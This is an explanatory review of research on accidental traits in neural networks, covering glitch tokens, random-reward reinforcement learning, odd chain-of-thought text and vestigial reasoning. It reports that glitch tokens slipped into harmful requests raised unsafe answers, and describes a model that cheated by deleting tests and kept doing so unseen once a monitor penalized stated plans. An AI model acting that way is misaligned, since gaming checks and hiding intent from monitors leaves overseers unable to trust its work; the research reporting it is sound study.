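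None of this leftover information is a complex trait, even when it looks sophisticated. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that suitable random networks with one hidden layer allow a simple readout of whether any two given input features are both present. A researcher who found such a readout in a trained model might conclude that training built a detector for that combination, even though random weights would have been enough. To show that the model uses the information, the researcher would have to alter that information and see whether the model's behavior changes.

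### Neurons that respond to one class

Some neurons in image classifiers respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as dogs, than to others. In 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested whether networks need this selectivity to recognize images by adding a term to the loss that penalized it.

In one network, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy on new images, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. Training networks to be more selective lowered accuracy in every case.

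These results show that networks can do without most of their class selectivity, but not that it arose by accident, because the penalty may have led training to a different solution that works as well. Selection also acts on the training loss, so training can produce a feature that lowers this loss but makes no difference to accuracy on new images.

In 2023 Omkar Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, examined when class selectivity matters during training. In ResNet-50 image classifiers, class-selective neurons appeared during the first few passes through the training data, then became rarer but didn't disappear. Suppressing selectivity early seriously harmed training, while suppressing it later had little effect on final accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons are a quick, simple solution that the network later stops relying on, and that those left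 in the finished network are vestigial.

If so, training probably did select for class selectivity, at least at first, and what remains is left over from an earlier solution rather than an accident. A researcher who studied only the finished network could easily get this wrong. They might see the neurons' obvious purpose and conclude that the network needs them, or remove the neurons and conclude that they never had a purpose.

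### Tokens that training hardly touched

The clearest case of behavior that no objective shaped involves rare tokens. Before training a language model, developers fix its vocabulary of tokens, usually by repeatedly merging character sequences that often occur together in a sample of text. The model represents each token in its input as a list of numbers, called an input embedding, which training adjusts. If a string is common in the sample but almost absent from the training text, it gets its own token, but the model never learns to process that token.

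In 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins reported that certain tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, behave strangely, for example by reliably insulting Watkins. The best known of these tokens is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found severely under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Several of those in StarCoder2, a code-writing model, came from a single document that demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be.

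Many models use separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens. In these models, if a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding has no effect on the loss. That embedding keeps its random starting value, or shrinks toward zero if the developers apply weight decay to it. Training does change the token's output embedding, because every step lowers the probability of tokens that didn't come next. This teaches the model never to write the missing token. If such a model can't repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it fails partly because it never learned to read the token and partly because training selected against writing it. GPT-2 uses the same embedding for reading and writing, so the pressure against writing the token also changes what the model reads, and the model's strange reaction to the token is partly a by-product of that pressure.

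Where the two embeddings are separate, no objective scored the model's reaction to reading such a token. The reaction is about as unselected as a disposition can be, but that doesn't make it complex. The model learned the grammar it uses in an insult, and some knowledge of what offends people, from ordinary text, so only the link between this token and the insult is accidental.

These reactions can survive later training. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that the odd responses of fine-tuned GPT-3 models correlated with those of the original models closely enough to identify which original each one came from. Fine-tuning probably preserved these reactions because its data didn't contain the tokens either.

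A model may respond oddly to a token even if it saw that token in training. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat the word for "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. GPT-5 answered with a word in Malayalam, an Indian language, that apparently means "people". The answer is wrong but close in meaning, so the model had probably learned something about the word. Finke also examined gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights that shares GPT-5's vocabulary. About 936 of its tokens had very small embeddings, as one would expect if they never occurred in training. But many strange tokens, including phrases from spam and adult websites, had unusually large embeddings, and GPT-5 recognized some of them.

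*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition, under which a token is a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. In the ten models tested, 12–20% of the vocabulary met this definition. That is far more than Land and Bartolo's estimate for severely under-trained tokens, so many of these failures must have causes other than severe under-training.

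Tang and colleagues repaired 85% of the glitch tokens without changing the models' weights by replacing each one with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. For example, a model given the single token "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but it correctly described a library of icons when the name was written as two words. After the repair, it gave the right answer for "fortawesome" too, because it already had the knowledge and had only failed to connect the single token to it.

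Such failures can matter for safety. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. Replacing the tokens reduced this to 6.1%. The models' refusals probably depend on recognizing a request, and glitch tokens interfere with that. Training is unlikely to have favored helping with harmful requests that contain these tokens. An unselected disposition can therefore have serious consequences without being complex.

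### Does the rest of the network come to depend on these accidents?

A simple accident could still be the first step toward something complex if other parts of the network came to depend on it. None of these studies shows that happening, and some of the accidents are poor candidates. When a token almost never appears in the training text, training barely shapes its embedding or adapts the other weights to it, so nothing comes to depend on the embedding. Class selectivity changed in the opposite direction, since the network depended on it early in training and could later do without it.

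Leftover information is more promising. A network trained to classify shapes might still carry information about color, and if developers later trained it to classify colors, it could use that information. This would be co-option of a single useful feature rather than of a set of parts that depend on one another.

A neuron shared by two features is the closest parallel to the proteins in constructive neutral evolution. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that networks might use context to tell the two features apart. Suppose a neuron responds to both airplanes and dogs, and a later layer checks for sky or grass to tell which one is present. That check would hide the confusion that sharing would otherwise cause, much as protein B hid the damage to protein A. If more features then came to share neurons because the check made sharing harmless, the network would come to depend on a check that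 it would not have needed if each feature had its own neuron.

The report also proposes a way to separate the features, which could test this idea. Researchers would copy the shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies to keep the network's output the same, add a little noise to the incoming weights, and continue training. If each copy took over one feature and the later check became unnecessary, the dependency would be easy to undo. If the copies stayed mixed in repeated runs, even though a network with separate neurons could reach the same loss, the accident would be hard to reverse, as a ratchet requires.

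## Can reinforcement learning change behavior when the reward carries no information?

No one has shown that an accident inside a trained network developed into anything complex. Chance can affect behavior more directly in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever happened to earn a reward. Several teams have tested this by rewarding models at random. Random rewards can't select for anything, so any change in behavior must come from chance or from the training algorithm.

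### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens or whole rollouts. The policy gradient is the direction in weight space that raises the average reward fastest. Calculating it exactly would mean scoring every possible rollout, so training estimates it from samples. For each sampled rollout,

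change in weights = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log(probability of the rollout)

The last factor is the direction that makes the sampled rollout more probable. The baseline is usually an estimate of the average reward, so the update makes rollouts that score above average more probable and the rest less probable.

Suppose a model can do only two things: open its answer with "Right", which has probability p, or with "So". Training adjusts the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are zero when p is 50%. A coin flip sets each reward to +1 or −1, so the average reward is zero and no baseline is necessary. With step size α, the log-odds change by

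- ±α(1 − p) if the model opens with "Right"
- ±αp if it opens with "So"

Both signs are equally likely, so the expected change is zero. The variance of one step is

α²[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = α²p(1 − p)

With α = 0.1 and p = ½, each step moves the log-odds up or down by 0.05. After 400 steps, the log-odds have typically moved by about 0.05 × √400 = 1, which takes the probability of "Right" from 50% to roughly 73% or 27%. Two runs with different seeds could easily end up with opposite habits.

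This is very similar to neutral drift in a small population. At p = ½, one of these steps changes p about as much as one generation of drift does in a population of 16/α² individuals, or 1,600. Doubling the step size is like cutting the population to 400. Unlike a gene variant, which a population can lose forever, the probability of "Right" never reaches exactly zero, and its changes become very small as it gets close.

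Drift requires rewards that differ from the baseline, but the rewards don't have to carry any information. If every answer earned +1 and there were no baseline, the log-odds would wander just as much, because each step would reinforce whichever opening was sampled. With a baseline of exactly 1, the reward minus the baseline would always be zero, so the log-odds wouldn't change.

Most of the experiments on random rewards use an algorithm called GRPO. It generates a group of rollouts for each question, often 16, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO with unreliable rewards. They define J as the probability that a correct answer earns the reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. In their basic equation, mistakes disappear if J is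 positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, only what they call "pure drift".

### Random rewards for math problems

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train language models on math questions with five different rewards. They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba built for mathematics, solved 49.4% of them before this training. The table gives its improvement after 300 steps.

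| Reward | Which rollouts earned it | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Those matching a common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each one with probability ½ | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The reward for wrong answers still carries information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward reinforced reasoning that was mostly sound. A rollout also had to state a readable answer to earn the reward. Training may therefore have selected for useful habits.

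The random reward has no such explanation. Most of the rollouts it rewarded were correct, but so were most of the ones it penalized, so this doesn't explain the improvement. The model improved more slowly than with the other rewards, but it also improved when the probability of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. When the probability was zero, every rollout got the same reward and the model didn't change.

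Other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI gained little from random or wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse.

### Code that never runs

Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it had no way to run the code. It wrote a program, predicted its output, and used the prediction in its answer. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as high as 95.6%.

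If each style had kept its original accuracy, this shift would have raised the overall score by about ten points, or half of the observed gain. The other half must have come from other improvements. Less repetition may account for some of it, since Shao and colleagues found that penalizing repetitive text also helped this model.

To test whether code helped cause the improvement, researchers made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score by 15 points without any training. But using code more often helps only if the model is good at solving problems with code. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. One version of OLMo already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without.

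Shao and colleagues also raised the untrained model's score to 68.8%, nearly as high as after training with random rewards, by putting a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each question. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompts achieve without training. That is a good reason to doubt that random rewards taught the model any mathematics, but the training did change its habits.

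### How clipping could favor common behavior

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to a safeguard called clipping. In their experiments, GRPO generated a batch of rollouts and then updated the weights eight times before generating more. To keep the model from changing too much on old rollouts, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability is more than 1.2 times what it was when the batch was generated, and stops discouraging a token once its probability falls below 0.8 times that value.

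Between these limits, random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down. Above the upper limit only the downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only the upward ones. Clipping therefore pulls each token back toward its old probability, but it treats common and rare tokens differently:

- A token with probability 85% can never pass its upper limit, which would be 102%, so clipping never pulls it down. It can still fall below its lower limit of 68%, where clipping pulls it up.
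- A token with probability 2% passes its upper limit at only 2.4%, so clipping often pulls it back down.

On average, common tokens should become more likely and rare ones less likely. This resembles biased mutation more than selection, because the push comes from how training generates changes, not from differences in reward. The average probability of the tokens the model generated rose during training with clipping but stayed about the same without it. The share of answers with code also rose with clipping. Some runs without clipping still reached high scores, apparently by luck.

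Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with algorithms that follow the policy gradient without bias. With random rewards, the unbiased algorithms left the model's math performance flat, while GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. In another test, with two equally good actions and no language model, GRPO drifted toward the action that was more probable at the start, but the plain policy gradient didn't.

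Machine translation researchers had noticed something similar years earlier. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes already likely words more likely, which it called the peakiness effect. According to *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), the earlier team saw this effect even when every reward was 1, and the translations improved. The 2021 paper's own experiments also made the model more peaked, but the translations did not improve.

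### Did the models remember the answers?

MATH-500 is older than the Qwen2.5 models, so its problems may have been in their training text. According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested Qwen2.5 on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. In Shao and colleagues' own results, the benefit of random rewards also largely disappeared on a 2025 competition held after the models' release.

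*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. If so, the rewards amplified memorization along with, or instead of, reasoning in code. That would matter a great deal for making a model better at math, but it matters less here because the model already had the memorized answers too.

### The dispute over clipping

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over different outputs, while the lower limit raises it. With random rewards, entropy fell in many model families. This sharpening therefore seems general, even though it improves accuracy in only some models.

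In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) agree that clipping lowers entropy but deny that it explains the better scores. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

This calculation doesn't rule out clipping. With random rewards, the rest of the update points in a different direction each time, so over n updates it adds up to only about √n times its usual size. A steady push from clipping would add up to n times its size. If that push were 17 times weaker than the rest of the update, the two totals would be equal after roughly 290 (17²) updates. But it is at least 17 times weaker, so it could also be far too weak to matter.

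Their experiments are better evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. A Llama model previously trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, but then its training became unstable and its score collapsed. So neither clipping nor a Qwen model is necessary for a gain.

Chen and colleagues suggest that random rewards do less damage to strong models because fewer of their rollouts are wrong. This could explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve, because under the paper's formula random rewards give correct rollouts no advantage over wrong ones on average, however accurate the model is.

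### The same coin flips, different results

In the newest experiments, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*) avoided the problem of memorized answers by generating new arithmetic word problems. They trained copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its development. At the end of the main pretraining stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 79.5 for correct rewards. The model's developers then trained it on a small amount of more carefully chosen, task-focused text. After that stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a baseline of 13.5%.

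The eight runs varied widely around that average. Four of them reached between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for nearly all of the gain. Elsewhere in this later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points at only three of twelve measurements.

Accuracy can rise on average without any bias toward correct answers. A model that starts at 13.5% has much more room to rise than to fall. If chance were equally likely to raise or lower its log-odds by 3, it would end at about 76% or 1%, which averages to 38%. Real accuracy depends on far more than one number, so this only illustrates how unbiased drift could produce a gain of the observed size.

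Mao and colleagues also trained an earlier and a later copy of the model on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the earlier copy, that copy gained 0.6 points on average and never finished above 9.5%, while the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and reached 80% in its best run. The difference must therefore have come from what each copy had already learned.

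In another test, the questions were strings of random tokens. When the instruction to solve a math problem remained, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% in some runs. When the instruction was random too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Even without math problems in training, the instruction apparently brought out math-related behavior for the random rewards to reinforce.

*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause of these gains as an open question because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. Chance and clipping probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on the setup.

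### Correct rewards can amplify an accident too

A reward can be informative about correctness and still say nothing about style. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly with code 20% of the time and correctly in words 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 70%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.3. The policy gradient raises the raw score of each kind of answer at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average:

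- code: 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14
- words: 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07

Both styles earn the same reward, but the more common one grows faster, so its lead widens. Rad and colleagues prove that in their model of GRPO, whichever type of correct answer was most probable at the start eventually takes over. Unlike drift, this process consistently favors the style that starts ahead. If the initial lead came from the random seed, training would turn that accident into a firm habit without rewarding one style more than the other.

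*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models whose pretraining data contained solutions in several formats. Reinforcement learning tended to make one format dominant. In one model with a billion weights, ordinary language became dominant even though another format was more accurate, and so earned more reward, at the start.

None of these processes created the behavior it amplified. Reasoning in code is fairly complex, because the program, the predicted output and the final answer have to fit together. Shao and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned it from worked examples in its pretraining text, where imitating them would have lowered the loss. Rad and colleagues' equations also imply that reinforcement learning can't amplify a type of answer whose probability is zero, and a behavior with several rare parts has a probability so low that it is practically zero. If three independent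 habits each appear in 1% of rollouts, all three appear together in one rollout in a million, and random rewards don't favor keeping the first habit until the others appear.

The code habit doesn't seem to keep growing with training either. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the share of answers with code rose sharply at first, then gradually fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

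## Why do reasoning models write text that seems to serve no purpose?

Random rewards can amplify habits that a model already has, such as reasoning in code. Developers normally reward correct answers instead. But a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a long text in which it tries out ideas, before its final answer. Reinforcement learning often scores only the answer, so the chain of thought can change in ways that no one selected for or intended.

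### Strange words and foreign scripts

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes transcripts from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. One includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", followed by more than ten repetitions of words such as "disclaim". In another, o3 gets stuck on "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then returns to the task in ordinary sentences.

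Other models mix languages. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had to add a reward for keeping to one language. The testing company Apollo Research found that non-Latin script made up 0.55% of reasoning tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 OpenAI coding model, according to the model's safety report. That is about 34 times the share in GPT-5 (0.016%). The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, but they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

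So strange text can still be useful. A Chinese word for "therefore" serves the same function as the English one, but it is hard to see what purpose repeating "disclaim" a tenth time could serve.

### How useless text survives

Training can reinforce useless text that appears in a successful rollout, because the reward applies to the whole rollout. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who happens to win in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

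Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and four succeed. Two of the successful attempts contain a meaningless repetition, and none of the failed ones do. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the GRPO algorithm gives each successful attempt an advantage of +1 and each failed attempt an advantage of −1. Both repetitions are in attempts with an advantage of +1, so training makes repetition more likely even though it didn't help the model succeed.

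The opposite result was equally likely. If the two repetitions fell at random among the eight attempts, both would be in successful attempts 21% of the time, both in failed attempts 21%, and one in each 57%, so the updates would cancel on average.

Rewarding whole rollouts doesn't steadily strengthen a harmless habit, even if the habit always follows good reasoning. Suppose a model repeats itself after 10% of good arguments and succeeds whether or not it does. With step size α, each success with the repetition raises the log-odds of repeating by 0.9α, and each success without it lowers them by 0.1α. Successes without it are nine times as common, so the average change is zero and the habit only drifts.

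Repetition can still become more common when the reasoning it follows does. If training raises the share of rollouts with good arguments from 20% to 80%, the share with a repetition rises from 2% to 8%, even though the model repeats itself after 10% of good arguments both before and after training.

### Gibberish that starts as a sampling accident

Developers have seen nonsense spread in this way. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a coding model, reports that gibberish usually lowered rewards and became rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it could increase, because some rollouts succeeded despite containing it. This happened especially in software tasks, where a rollout could run to 128 turns and a single reward covered a great deal of text.

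Meta's researchers stopped the increase by discarding every rollout that contained a rare token the model had given a probability below about one in a million. The filter's success suggests that the gibberish wasn't a private language, because a model that used these tokens as words would give them a high probability where their meaning fit.

Zyphra's *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) examines where such nonsense tokens come from. They were unrelated to the text before them, and the text after them mostly continued as if they weren't there. At these points, the model's three most probable tokens typically had a combined probability of about 70%, and the top one was a sensible continuation, often "the". The remaining probability was spread over a very large number of other tokens, and random sampling had picked one of them.

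Such accidents are likely in long texts. If 200,000 unsuitable tokens each have a one-in-a-billion probability at each step, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens will contain about two of them on average. When Zyphra's researchers excluded extremely improbable tokens from the draw, the share of responses with suspected gibberish fell from 19.9% to 0.1% in their worst-affected copy of the model.

They also found that training was likely to reinforce gibberish when it appeared in successful rollouts. Drift could explain this, since a rare habit has much more room to rise than to fall, as did OLMo-2-7B's low accuracy before training with random rewards. These tokens are the clearest hitchhikers in language models' reasoning, but they are isolated errors with no complexity.

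### Padding that the score rewards

Some text that doesn't help with the task still raises the model's reward. In early tests of ZAYA1, Zyphra's researchers subtracted from each reward a measure of how far the model had moved from the version that wrote the text, intending it as a penalty. But the measure was negative on average for text from an outdated version, so subtracting it gave a small bonus for each token. Rollouts kept getting longer without better results. The researchers' working explanation is that this bonus caused the growth, and they removed the term.

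Meta's researchers removed a similar bias from GRPO. The original algorithm divides a rollout's update by its length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalized only a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000. In both cases training selected for length, even though the extra text did nothing to solve the problem. To show that training didn't select for padding, researchers would have to check both how the algorithm calculates its updates and what the developers meant to reward.

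### Reasoning that has lost its job

Even sensible-looking reasoning can be useless. Caleb Biddulph, in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, proposes that much of it is vestigial, like an organ that an animal's ancestors needed. The main example is an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues in which a model approves or rejects loan applications. The reward follows a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. Biddulph's account has four steps:

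1. At first, the model approves some Canadians by chance, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before those decisions.
2. If the reasoning mentions that the applicant is Canadian as a point in their favor, the model is more likely to approve, so training reinforces the mention too.
3. The model also learns to connect nationality with approval directly, without writing anything about it.
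4. Once the direct connection works as well as the written argument, the argument no longer affects the reward. Training neither strengthens nor removes it.

Training did select for the mention of nationality in step 2. It only later became unnecessary, as class-selective neurons seem to in image classifiers.

To test this account, Arditi made the trained model give its decision immediately. Its agreement with the hidden rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the model can mostly do without the reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But if guessing would be right half the time, the model lost roughly a third to a half of its advantage over guessing, so the written reasoning may still have helped it decide.

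Biddulph also discusses a rule that rewards approving applicants with a *negative* net income. Training then favored irrelevant remarks, such as comments on an applicant's master's degree. Biddulph says these remarks don't help the model, but they probably did early in training. They replaced the obvious argument that a high income is good, and that argument led to the wrong decision.

A reader of Biddulph's post objected that a penalty on length would mostly eliminate vestigial reasoning, and Biddulph agreed that it probably would. With such a penalty, useless text is no longer neutral, because it lowers the reward. But a small penalty may not be enough to remove it, just as natural selection can't reliably remove a slightly harmful mutation from a small population. A useless passage of 50 tokens makes a rollout of 10,000 tokens only 0.5% longer, and random differences between rollouts could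 easily hide such a small penalty.

### Six explanations

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning, which can operate together. He predicts that deleting the strange text would hurt the model's performance a lot if the text is a better language for reasoning, and little or not at all if it is a by-product. The other predictions in the table follow from how each explanation works.

| Explanation | Why the text appears | What happens if someone deletes it |
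|---|---|---|
| Better language | It expresses ideas more efficiently than English | Accuracy falls a lot |
| By-product | It happened to accompany good reasoning | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Context refresh | It separates the model from a line of thought that was going nowhere | Accuracy falls, but unrelated filler would work as well |
| Obfuscation | It hides reasoning from human readers | Accuracy falls, because the hidden reasoning is gone |
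| Natural drift | The model's language has wandered, like a dialect on a remote island | Accuracy falls, but a plain English translation would work as well |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere with each other | Accuracy stays the same or improves |

Deletion alone can't separate these explanations, since four of them predict a loss of accuracy. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, combine three tests. They remove the chain of thought, paraphrase it, or replace it with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task. If the model gave its answer a probability of p before the change and p′ after it, the size of the effect is

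(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

This score is 0 if the change makes no difference and approaches 1 as p′ approaches zero. A fall from 90% to 10% gives 0.91. A secret code should stop working when it is paraphrased, while text that only gives the model more room to compute should still work when it is replaced. The team deliberately trained models to reason in these ways and could tell the models apart using the tests. To test the explanations of o3's repetitions, researchers would have to apply the changes to the strange passages alone.

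There is little evidence that this text is a better language for reasoning. DeepSeek's developers found that rewarding R1 for the share of its words in the intended language slightly reduced its performance, so mixing languages may have helped a little. But any extra objective competes with the main one, so we would expect a small drop even if the mixing was useless. When someone asked o3 to explain a string of its own strange words, it tried reading them as initials and ciphers, found no meaning, and began repeating the string. This is some evidence that the words weren't a language, though models can't always explain how they work.

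A model needs a reason to hide something before it will obfuscate its reasoning, and 1a3orn doubts that one arises unless developers penalize what the chain of thought contains. Biddulph describes an experiment in which OpenAI imposed such a penalty on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by deleting the tests. Once a monitor penalized open plans to cheat, the model wrote long attempts at an honest solution and then deleted the tests anyway. The penalty selected against stating the plan, but the honest-looking attempts may be left over from earlier training.

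Conflicting habits should cause trouble mainly on unfamiliar questions, and 1a3orn doesn't expect them to make strange text much more common as training goes on. Zyphra's researchers found that models were less certain even before the gibberish appeared, perhaps because the problems were hard. But the rise in gibberish that Meta saw late in training needs another explanation, such as hitchhiking.

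### An experiment and its rerun

The most direct evidence that strange text is useful comes from Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Jose tested 14 models and found that R1 and some others often wrote nonsense before giving a coherent answer, and wrote more of it on harder questions. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility, accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the illegible parts helped, but cutting also shortened the reasoning, so the drop alone doesn't show that the strange words mattered.

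A more basic problem with the R1 results is that they changed when a different company ran the model. R1's weights are public, and Jose had used a copy run by an outside company. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026) repeated the experiment with the same code but another company's copy. A separate model scored how illegible the reasoning was in three answers to each of 100 difficult science questions. The average score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. None of the new texts scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported that 29.4% scored above 7.

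The new copy was also more accurate. On the questions where the original's reasoning had been least legible, the new copy got 48% wrong, compared with 78% for the original. The most likely explanation is that the first company had set up the model badly. If so, much of R1's nonsense came from that setup rather than from selection or drift in training.

Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims, but replied that illegible reasoning could still help a model, even if clear reasoning would help more. In a separate test with 100 answers to each of 100 questions, Jose had found very little overall relationship between legibility and accuracy. The rerun covered only R1, so it doesn't explain the strange text in o3, which outsiders can't run themselves.

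### Did safety training cause o3's repetitions?

Researchers who had studied o3's transcripts later obtained a few from an earlier stage of its training, after the main reinforcement learning but before safety training. These already used some words in unusual ways, such as "Myself" as a name for the model. But long repetitions of words like "disclaim" and "illusions" were far rarer than in the later transcripts. The researchers concluded that safety training, which included fine-tuning on chains of thought, was largely responsible for the repetitions.

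Critics agree that the repetitions probably do nothing, but they dispute what the earlier transcripts imply about reinforcement learning in general. The researchers think the odd vocabulary shows that a model's language drifts by default when only its answers earn rewards. The critics reply that even the early version of o3 was harder to read than other companies' models, so something about OpenAI's training may have been unusual. It's also possible that other companies trained their models to write clearly, though outsiders seldom know.

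A handful of transcripts is too little evidence to settle this. But if safety training did cause the repetitions, the best-known example of useless reasoning would be a by-product of fine-tuning, possibly even of fine-tuning meant to improve the model's behavior. It wouldn't have arisen the way the red socks story suggests.

### From accident to use

Text that begins as an accident could later become useful. 1a3orn imagines a repetition that first spreads by luck, then persists because it breaks up unproductive lines of thought, and finally becomes part of the model's reasoning. In a comment on the post, Jose suggests that even meaningless tokens could help a model by giving it more computation before it must answer, since it does a fixed amount for each token. Jose expected that removing these tokens would make performance slightly worse.

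Two experiments show how the early stages might look. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers gave a model examples with lists of irrelevant words before the answer, then trained it on arithmetic with reinforcement learning. On four-digit multiplication, the model settled on colors, fruits and the NATO alphabet within about 30 steps. Using this filler instead of none raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by only about 1%, with little gain in single-attempt accuracy. On longer calculations, the model kept switching between kinds of filler until late in training, and the benefit was not much larger. Filler may help slightly, but the choice of words looks like drift.

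*Thinking Without Words* (2026) had a model reason with new tokens that had no meaning, starting from random sequences of them. During reinforcement learning, one token became much more common than the others, which the paper interprets as a sign that it was useful in many situations. It may have been, but drift would also make some tokens more common than others, so uneven use doesn't show that a token has acquired a function.

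A model could also come to depend on text that gives it no benefit. If a certain passage always comes before the answer during training, the weights adapt to producing answers after that passage. Deleting it then puts the model in an unfamiliar situation and lowers its accuracy, so training would start to favor keeping the passage. In constructive neutral evolution, one protein comes to depend on another in much the same way.

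The loan model may be an example, if Biddulph is right that it did worse without its reasoning only because the format was unfamiliar. But the dependency would probably be easy to undo. Biddulph expects that with a penalty on length, the model would eventually learn to decide without writing any reasoning. If this were a ratchet, further training couldn't remove the text so easily.

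## How does a trait rewarded in one setting appear where it was never rewarded?

The useless text in a chain of thought usually appears in the kind of task that was rewarded, but other traits spread to situations where they were never rewarded. OpenAI has published a detailed account of one such trait, a habit of mentioning goblins.

### The goblin habit

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher noticed it mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch and "gremlin" by 52%.

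Goblin mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company connected them to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Choosing it gave the model instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other answers.

The instructions explain part of this difference. Reinforcement learning also used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared rollouts for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", this reward favored the ones with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. In Sober's terms, this shows selection *of* the words but not quite selection *for* them, because answers that used them may also have been more playful in other ways. Researchers could test this by replacing each "goblin"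 with a duller word and scoring the answers again.

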